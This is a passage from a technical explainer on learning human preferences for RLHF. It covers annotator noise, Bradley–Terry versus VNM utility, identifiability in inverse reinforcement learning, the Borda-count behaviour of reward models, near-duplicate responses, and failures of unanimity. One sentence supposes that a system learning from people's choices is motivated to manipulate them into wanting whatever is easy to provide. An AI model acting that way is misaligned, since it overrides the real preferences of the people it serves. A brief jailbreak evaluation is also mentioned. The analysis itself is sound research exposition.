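As the earlier RLHF example showed, a 73 to 27 split between two responses can come from random error or from stable disagreement between people. A third possibility is that each person's answers depend on how someone puts the question. The explanations predict different results when the study asks again:

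| | Same person, same question | Another person, same question | Same person, new order, wording or menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Varies by chance | Varies by chance | Varies by chance |
| Stable disagreement | Same answer | May differ consistently | Same answer |
| Inconsistency within a person | Same answer | May be the same | Changes predictably |

The rate at which annotators agree isn't enough to tell whether they disagree because of errors or because their preferences differ. If everyone prefers the first of two responses but errs 27 per cent of the time, two people agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. If 73 people in 100 reliably prefer the first response and 27 the second, two people also agree about 60 per cent of the time. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the two cases, because people repeat their answers 61 per cent of the time in the first case and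 always in the second.

Few preference datasets have the same person judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time, rising to 74 per cent where they had first called one response much better and falling to 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. If their preferences were stable and they erred independently with probability e each time, their two choices would differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A 32 per cent rate of disagreement then implies an error rate of 20 per cent. This is a rough estimate from very few people, and some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other response.

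Annotators can disagree through error even when they share a preference. If four such annotators each err independently 15 per cent of the time, they will fail to be unanimous on 48 per cent of pairs, so a disagreement rate of 39 per cent doesn't by itself show that tastes differ. Pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses are better evidence, and these made up 11 per cent of MultiPref and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2. The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified also point to differences in taste, although they inferred those causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators again.

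To test whether a person's judgments are consistent, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two responses. Order seems to have little effect on people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data with randomised positions, in which people picked the second response almost exactly half the time, while one language model used as a judge picked it over 60 per cent of the time. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response 41.6 per cent of the time and the first 36.5 per cent, but this may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

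People's stated preferences can depend on how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short routes in a driving game with known rewards. A person might prefer the route that collected more reward or the one that showed better decisions. These can differ if one route picks up a small reward while the other heads for a larger one it has not yet reached. Changing only the question moved people's answers towards one standard or the other in some of the tests. The rewards in the game stayed the same, so the wording changed what people thought they were being asked to compare.

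Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when an experimenter reverses their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They objected in only 9 per cent of these cases, and some praised the rejected response in detail. This suggests that written justifications are poor evidence of why someone chose a response. The result is weaker evidence that the choices themselves were unstable, because nobody asked participants to choose again, and a normal pipeline would have recorded their original click. Some participants also drew on the response they had really chosen when explaining the switched one, so they had not simply adopted the new choice.

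### Which departures are large?

Cycles appear to be the smallest departure from the axioms. Tversky had to design his gambles and select his participants to produce them, and most of the resulting choices are consistent with transitive preferences that vary. Cycles between whole language models are also hard to find. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in a majority of votes in Arena data, although some stricter forms of transitivity failed. Bakshi and colleagues found that models built to capture cycles predicted unseen votes barely better than ordinary scores did.

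These results average over many prompts, so they could miss cycles among answers to a single prompt. Human data on such cycles are scarce. A dataset can reveal a person's cycle only if that person compares all three pairs among three answers, and rankings like those of the InstructGPT contractors can't contain a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles on single questions, but in the judgments of three language models rather than people, and found rates of 4.7, 12.2 and 15.3 per cent.

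Violations of Luce's rule are moderate in chatbot comparisons. Ordinary scores put the odds between related models about 9 per cent too close to even, and correcting this barely changes the leaderboard order. The error matters most to developers who want to measure how much a new version improves on the last one.

Violations of independence can be much larger, at least when one option is certain, though their size depends on the experiment's design and on how much of the effect is error. Comparisons of chatbot answers can't show whether annotators violate independence, because each answer is a fixed text and not a lottery. RLHF still relies on independence when it ranks policies by their expected score.

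Incompleteness is harder to measure. In more than a third of the Arena votes, the voter named no winner, but nobody knows how many of those voters had a preferential gap.

In training data, human judgments depart most from the assumption that one score per response describes everyone. Annotators often disagree with each other, and they often fail to repeat their own choices when the difference between two responses seems slight. Neither necessarily violates a VNM axiom, because people with consistent preferences can disagree, and someone with a stable utility function can still click the wrong button.

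## Can a utility function be recovered from people's choices?

Even if one person has stable preferences and answers as many questions as we like, we may not be able to work out their utilities. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. What we can identify about a person's utilities depends on the kind of choices we observe.

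### What unlimited choices reveal

If Ana never makes mistakes, her choices between the train, the coach and home show only how she ranks them. Her choices between lotteries over these options also determine the ratios between her utility differences.

How often people make mistakes can also indicate how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose Ana picks the train over the coach 90 per cent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in scores. If β is 1, the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If we don't know β, a difference of 1.1 with a β of 2 fits equally well.

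| Unlimited data from one person | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of outcomes | Everything except the ranking |
| Choices between lotteries | The unit and the zero point |
| Bradley–Terry choices, β unknown | The unit and the zero point |
| Bradley–Terry choices, β known | The zero point |

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their utility function than one who doesn't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for comparisons of whole sequences of actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, and on asking about each pair of sequences often enough to measure the exact choice probability.

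The Bradley–Terry form follows if each option's utility gets a random disturbance from the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution and the person picks the option with the higher total. As Halpern and colleagues note, other disturbances lead to other training objectives. It is also hard to tell from people's choices which distribution is correct. If someone picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will pick A over C 98.8 per cent of the time, while a model with normally distributed disturbances predicts 99.5 per cent. Distinguishing the two would take roughly a thousand answers to the same question.

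### Two meanings of utility

Lottery choices and error rates both fix the ratios between utility differences, but the two sets of ratios need not match. Suppose Ana picks the train over the coach 90 per cent of the time, and the coach over staying home equally often. On a scale where home is 0 and the train is 1, the Bradley–Terry model puts the coach at 0.5, while her choices between lotteries put it at 0.6. A system that used the Bradley–Terry scores would buy her a standby ticket with a 0.55 chance of the train and a 0.45 chance of staying home, although she would rather take the coach.

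VNM utility measures the intensity of a preference by the risks a person would accept, while Bradley–Terry measures it by how consistently they choose the option they prefer. But consistency also depends on how easy the options are to compare. If a person offered £10 or £10.01 takes the larger sum 99.9 per cent of the time, the difference in scores is 6.9. The same person might choose one career over another only 60 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.4, even though far more is at stake.

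RLHF treats Bradley–Terry scores as VNM utilities when it ranks policies by their expected score. Suppose an annotator comparing answers to a medical question picks an excellent answer over a mediocre one 90 per cent of the time, and the mediocre one over a dangerous one 99 per cent of the time. If the dangerous answer's score is set to 0, the mediocre answer scores 4.6 and the excellent one 6.8. A policy that gives the excellent answer 70 per cent of the time and the dangerous one 30 per cent has an expected score of 4.8, so it ranks above a policy that always gives the mediocre answer.

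The annotator might accept at most a 1 per cent chance of the dangerous answer. The VNM utility gap between dangerous and mediocre is then 99 times the gap between mediocre and excellent. Bradley–Terry scores would have the same ratio only if the annotator picked the dangerous answer by mistake just once in about 10⁹⁴ comparisons.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns VNM utilities. If every annotator were like this one, summing their Bradley–Terry scores would favour a policy that all of them reject, which violates the Pareto condition. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) defines each annotator's utility through Gumbel disturbances and cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify averaging those utilities. The theorem supports this only if those utilities also describe the annotators' attitudes to risk.

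A person's error rates when comparing options may reveal little about their attitude to risk. Skalse and colleagues' paper on reward learning comes close to stating this problem, because it recognizes that information about the intensity of preferences comes from the noise in comparisons. Yet it uses the same total reward to model both noisy comparisons and choices between lotteries. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the field, treats Bradley–Terry as an assumption and discusses cycles and differences between annotators as violations of it, but the problem can arise without either.

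The two kinds of utility agree if a person's error rate depends only on the difference in expected VNM utility. Researchers can test this by offering choices between gambles, as Mazeika and colleagues did with language models. Annotators could choose between a guaranteed mediocre answer and a gamble with equal chances of an excellent answer and a dangerous one.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

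Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour over time instead of from separate comparisons. Ng and Russell noted that a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. They therefore looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but the data don't show that this reward is the right one.

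Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to distinguish. Suppose Ana can go from home to a café, which is worth 8 to her, or walk to the square, which is worth nothing in itself, and take a train from there, which is worth 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the train is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from home, so she walks to the square. Now consider different rewards:

| Step | Original reward | Alternative reward |
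|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 8 | 8 |
| Home to square | 0 | −18 |
| Square to train | 10 | 30 |
| Total for the train route | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −18 + 0.9 × 30 = 9 |

The alternative makes it look as though Ana hates the square and loves the train, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour. It is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add

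γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is −20 for the square and 0 elsewhere. What a step adds on the way into a state, the next step takes away on the way out. The total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state, so every plan from there keeps its place in the ranking.

For each kind of data, Skalse and colleagues listed the changes to a reward function that cannot be detected from that data. The table omits rewards for steps that can never occur, and its entries for noisy choices apply when β is known.

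| Unlimited data | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any that keep the same best actions |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, and a change of unit |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state |
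| Noisy comparisons of any parts of histories | None |

The last row is so precise because it includes comparisons between a single step and nothing at all, which fix the zero point.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the system will use the reward. Most of these sources are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from, because the same actions are optimal under every reward consistent with the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only a ranking, and planning under uncertainty requires more than that.

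The ambiguity can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose Ana's bus is on time 80 per cent of the time. A reward of 5 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late averages 4, and so does a reward of 0 for arriving on time and 20 for arriving late. Her choices in this town can't distinguish the two. In a town where half the buses are late, the first reward makes the bus worth 2.5 and the second makes it worth 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the two environments, the learned reward could give that action any average value in the new one. Data from several environments can narrow the range. The problem disappears if the designer can assume that rewards don't depend on how an action turns out.

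### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed we know how the person's behaviour depends on their reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

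Suppose Gina sets her alarm for seven every evening and switches it off every morning. Most people would say that she wants to get up but gives in to tiredness. Other explanations fit just as well:

| What Gina wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To get up at seven | She plans sensibly but gives in to tiredness |
| Nothing | She would behave like this whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
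| To do anything except what she does | She always picks the worst action |
| To oversleep | She acts as the first Gina would, by pursuing the opposite of her goal |

Any reward function fits any behaviour, since some planner would ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because all these pairs of planner and reward function make the same predictions in every situation.

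The potential loss is large. Suppose the available policies are worth between 0 and 100 to Gina under some reward R, and a system picks one worth v. Compared with the best policy, she loses 100 − v if R is right and v if the opposite reward is right. These losses add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. Whichever policy the system picks, Gina could lose at least half of what is at stake.

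Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any correct pair of planner and reward can generate Gina's behaviour, since a program only has to run the planner on the reward. If the simplest pair takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the instruction to run it takes 10, then her behaviour takes at most 1,010 bits.
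2. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table follow from the behaviour with another short instruction, such as "reward whatever she does". If this also takes 10 bits, they need at most 1,020. They are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
3. The explanation people would accept is probably longer, because it has to say how strong each of her biases is in each situation.

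The paper proves the first two steps for programming languages whose basic instructions are short. It argues for the third but labels it a conjecture. It notes, for example, that seeing an irrelevant number beforehand affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people disagree about which choices in Allais's problem are rational. But even without the third step, simplicity can't settle which explanation is right. The explanation in which Gina wants to oversleep reverses both the planner and the reward of the first one, adding only a few bits.

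Measures of simplicity that also count running time don't solve the problem. It does help to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people routinely judge what others want and their judgments often agree.

Even the weak assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random rules out the explanations in which Gina wants nothing or always picks the worst action. But it doesn't rule out the explanation in which she wants to do exactly what she does, and so never makes a mistake. To exclude that one, a designer has to assume that people make mistakes, and then say which of their actions are mistakes.

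Richer data may also help, but only with further assumptions. If we ask Gina what she wants, her answer is one more piece of behaviour, which a suitable planner can also explain. Treating it as evidence of her goals assumes that people usually try to say what they want.

We could also look inside the person's decision process. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think that her cards are better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. Her action is the same either way, but an algorithm that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good suggests that she wants money. This only works if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

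Choices are also harder to interpret when the system learning from them can influence people. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they wanted. A system that assumes they wanted it has an incentive to manipulate people into wanting whatever is easy to provide.

The theorem shows that learning preferences from choices requires assumptions, such as noisy rationality, that data can't replace, so errors in those assumptions matter. It doesn't show that learning preferences is hopeless.

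### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A model of human choice is misspecified if people don't behave as it assumes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a model as robust to a particular misspecification if a system that relies on the model is still guaranteed to learn a reward close to the true one.

Some errors are harmless when all the choices come from one person. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures the standard models tolerate, and a wrong β is among them. It only rescales the learned rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In RLHF, however, a wrong β would change the trained policy even with one person's choices, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty weight λ.

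Errors about how people discount the future are more dangerous. Suppose a system assumes that Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and sees her walk to the square for the train. Rewards of −1,800 for the walk and 2,010 for the train would explain her choice, because their discounted total is 9 and the café is worth 8. But if her real discount factor is 0.89, the total falls to −11, and the system would send her to the café. By her original rewards, the train route is worth 8.9, so it is still the better choice.

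*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a very small error in the assumed model of how a person chooses can lead to a badly wrong learned reward. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. For nearly every standard model, any error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed beliefs about what actions will lead to, removes any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5, at which point the learned reward has little to do with the real one.

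They also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is robust to small changes in behaviour. For example, someone who barely prefers tea to coffee behaves almost the same as someone who barely prefers coffee to tea, because both choose almost at random, yet their rankings are opposite. Reversing such a weak preference does the person little harm, but the measure ignores how much the person cares, so the result makes the problem sound worse than it is.

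The discount result is also limited because it allows rewards as strange as −1,800 and 2,010, which a designer could exclude in advance. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but warn that the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though their first result is negative. When actions vary continuously, for any dataset and any model of the person, there is a possible person who behaves as closely to the model as we like, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof constructs someone who behaves as the model predicts except in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. In their example, this person is a billion times more likely to choose an action in one such interval if their reward has a particular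 unusual form. Seeing that action is then strong evidence for the unusual reward, but the system's model of the person leaves this out.

Real people are unlikely to be so awkward. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that an action becomes steadily less likely as the reward moves away from the one that best explains it. The average squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most

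(2/c) × the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

where c measures how quickly the likelihood falls. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. That bound is loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it is about 9, whereas the divergence between always taking one of the five actions and choosing among them at random is only 1.6.

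They tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Simulated players underestimated the role of chance, undervalued future rewards or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the assumed model of the player led to small errors in the inferred reward. The team also recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy.

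These experiments are encouraging, but in each one the system had to learn only one number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so compensating rewards like those in Ana's walk were not possible. Whether such rewards are possible also explains much of the difference between the two papers, since Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, while Skalse and Abate consider every reward that would fit.

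*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found larger effects in simulations of people with various biases, using randomly generated tasks and a driving task. When the system had a correct model of the bias, it could still infer the reward fairly well, and some biases even made this easier. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality made the inference far less accurate than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A system that assumes they saw both infers that the two are worth about the same.

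A system's errors about a person's options have similar effects. If the trains were cancelled and the system doesn't know it, Ana's trip by coach looks like evidence that she prefers coaches. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues which found that such errors are catastrophic in some cases.

A system could try to learn people's biases along with their rewards. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

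*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends the analysis to comparisons, for a system that can't observe the whole situation and has a slightly wrong model of how it changes. The error in the learned reward then has two parts, one from having too few comparisons and one from the system's mistaken beliefs. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first.

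*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that any departure from Bradley–Terry, however small, raises the number of comparisons needed for n responses from roughly n log n to roughly n². This is because Bradley–Terry describes 1,000 responses with 999 score differences, while a developer without it would have to learn 499,500 separate choice probabilities. However, the claim concerns worst-case departures, and a developer who is content with the best-fitting scores may not need to learn every pair.

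## What does RLHF compute when annotators disagree?

Inferring one person's utilities from their choices requires a model of how that person makes mistakes. RLHF fits the same kind of model to the pooled choices of many people. It still assigns each response a score when the annotators' preferences differ, even though there is then no true score to find. A theorem about voting shows which responses get the higher scores.

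### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If a developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every response its own score, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores do.

The proof uses only the derivative of the loss. Let P(y over z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, and set β to 1. The average loss on this pair is

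−P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z over y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))

As r(y) rises, this loss changes at the rate

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can lower the total loss, so these gaps must add up to zero over all z:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. If we count a comparison of y with itself as half a win on both sides, the left-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses. Since f is the same for every response and always rises with t, a response has a higher r(y) exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

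Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three responses in the order a, b, c, the other 45 per cent rank them b, c, a, and nobody makes mistakes. The Borda scores are (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55 for a, (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725 for b and (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225 for c. The best-fitting rewards are 0.99, 1.52 and 0 respectively, so b comes first, although a majority prefers a to both b and c.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Share the rewards predict |
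|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55% | 37% |
| a against c | 55% | 73% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The rewards predict each response's average win rate correctly (37 and 73 average to 55), but they get every single pair wrong.

If the developer drops c, then a beats b by 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward. Everyone agrees that c is worse than b, yet including c can change which of a and b gets the higher reward. RLHF therefore violates independence, which is how it avoids Arrow's conclusion. If the developer samples a and b equally often, b wins only when c makes up more than a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison, so the model that generates the responses influences which one wins.

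The result is not obviously bad, since everyone ranks b first or second, while 45 per cent of annotators rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. They also report the classic criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Ernst Zermelo found the equation that sets predicted win rates equal to actual ones in 1929, while working out how to rate players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. According to Halpern and colleagues, all four assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda voting in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF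 in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The same proof applies, but every P(y over z) is now 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many majority contests it wins. Ranking by that number is called the Copeland rule. In the example, a wins two contests, b one and c none, so a comes first. The learned scores would grow without limit here, but the usual penalty on large scores prevents that and keeps the order. The Copeland rule follows the majority wherever majorities form a consistent order, but it treats a 51 to 49 split like a unanimous vote. In Mishra's example, where majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each response wins one contest and all three tie.

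Borda voting also rewards people who misreport their preferences. If the 55 per cent who like a best all claim to prefer c to b, b's Borda score falls from 0.725 to 0.45, and a wins with 0.55. It would be enough for slightly more than 35 per cent of all annotators to do this. A company's contractors may have little reason to try, but users who know that their votes train a model on a political question might.

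### Disagreement as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. The theorem holds for all hidden context, including a person's mood or an instruction to judge by one criterion rather than another.

In their main example, a company trains an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The few who need the grants would benefit greatly from the information. The average benefit across all customers is large, but the majority's mild preference decides the comparison, so the assistant learns to leave the information out.

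A response's Borda score is also the share of responses that each person ranks below it, averaged across people. It therefore depends on where each person ranks the response, not on how much they prefer it to the next one. That can protect a group from a few people with extreme preferences, but in the Pell Grant case it harms the students who need help. Borda agrees with average utility if people's departures from the average are random and independent across responses, and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case violates the last condition, because people differ much more about the grant information than about the alternative.

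Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting such cases with distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution over possible utilities instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance, using the same formula as the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility levels. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response or that the criteria for judging it conflict.

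The first test of the method used simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option x at or above 0.8 was worth 2x to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its average utility was still x. Standard training closely matched the Borda scores. The theorem gives option 0.9 a Borda score of 0.5, the same as option 0.4, although option 0.9 is worth more than twice as much on average. The distributional models correctly estimated a high variance for options above 0.8.

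They then used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested what each reward model had learned on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. In each pair, one response was safe and the other gave the harmful answer.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Matches human helpfulness judgments |
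|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-level, average utility | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-level, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row scores each response by the bottom of its range, so a response does badly if it looks terrible by either criterion. The improvement comes from this caution, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used the average. The distributional models also detected that the data were mixed. On the combined data, the mean-and-variance version attributed 0.53 of the variation to the responses themselves rather than to hidden context, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate sets.

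The experiment was partly designed to make the problem visible. In the original data, the harmlessness judgments mostly concerned dangerous requests, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They tested only which response a reward model prefers and did not train a chatbot on it. Scoring by the lowest 1 per cent also gives something close to a veto to whoever objects most, which is sensible when the objection is that an answer is dangerous, but much less so when a small group dislikes an accurate answer about religion.

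*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of conflicting groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved for every group at once. This avoids averaging the groups' preferences, but someone still has to choose among the policies it finds.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators rank the responses a, b, c and 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. The Borda scores are 0.70 for a and 0.65 for b, so a wins. If the model also produces a second version of c that nobody can tell from the first, b beats it every time, while a beats it only 70 per cent of the time. b's score rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.77 and a's stays at 0.70, so b wins.

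A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the other responses' scores and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. They prove that standard RLHF does not meet this definition.

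Their remedy is to weight the comparisons. A response's weight is the proportion of randomly chosen points in the space of possible responses that are nearer to it than to any other response in the sample, so two near-copies share the weight that one would have had. The loss on each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses. In the example, the two versions of c count for half each, b's score returns to 0.65 and a wins again. The method is provably robust if annotators' preferences change gradually from one response to similar ones. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies also affected it significantly less than they affected standard training.

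The guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. "Yes" and "no" differ by one word, whereas two long explanations of the same point may share few words, so a measure that only compares words would merge the wrong responses. The weights also favour isolated responses. A bizarre answer may get a large weight because it is the nearest response to a large part of the space, even though models would rarely produce it.

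The weighted scores still follow win rates, so they don't measure average utility. Procaccia and colleagues show that for any RLHF algorithm, there is a population whose average rewards are arbitrarily far from what the algorithm learns.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

Borda voting never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to it, so y does at least as well as z against every other response and also beats z. In 2020, Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Procaccia proved that the fitted scores respect unanimity for a wide class of models of noisy choice, including the one with normally distributed errors. They also proved that extra wins for a response never lower its position. But the scores don't always follow the majority, as the first example showed.

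These guarantees assume that each response's score can be set independently of the others. In practice, a reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes the score from features of the text. In the simplest design, a language model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that such a linear reward can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

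Suppose, for example, that the only features are detail and accuracy. Seventy per cent of annotators value a unit of each equally, and the other 30 per cent want as little detail as possible and don't care about accuracy. Everyone judges the same 21 pairs without mistakes.

| Number of pairs | First response's extra detail | First response's extra accuracy | Prefer the first | Learned difference in reward |
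|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 0.92 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 100% | −0.09 |

The best-fitting reward weights detail at 0.73 and accuracy at 0.20. In the last pair, the first response is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate. The larger group prefers it because it gains more in accuracy than it loses in detail, and the smaller group prefers it because it is shorter. But its reward is 0.09 lower than the second response's (0.3 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.73 = −0.09).

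In the first 20 pairs, annotators prefer the more detailed response 70 to 30, whether or not it is also more accurate. On those pairs alone, the best fit would give detail a weight of 0.85 and accuracy a weight of zero. The last pair raises the weight on accuracy, but it is only one pair, and its two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the training loss.

This effect depends on disagreement. If everyone had the larger group's preferences, the fit could keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights until it ranked every pair correctly. When annotators disagree, large weights raise the loss because they give the minority's choices a probability near zero. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget, which the fit spends on the differences that are most common or largest.

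No shortage of suitable linear rewards causes the failure. Weights of 1 and 1, which are the larger group's own, rank the last pair correctly. Ge and colleagues' theorem covers nearly any convex loss a developer might use in place of the logistic one. Their own construction has six responses to a single prompt, which Hollender and Kraiczy reduce to four. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that the published proof contains a wrong parameter value, but that correcting it saves the theorem.)

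Large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous, but the reward in the example would also be wrong if only 95 per cent of them preferred the first response in the last pair. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is more common when the "annotators" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then be better than another by every principle and still get a lower reward.

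Developers also usually train the features along with the final weights, so a reward model can be much more flexible than a fixed weighted sum. Even so, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. The counterexamples have to grow with the reward model, however. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. No fixed size therefore guarantees unanimity, but the results give little information about how often a large reward model violates it in practice.

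### What it costs to restore the axioms

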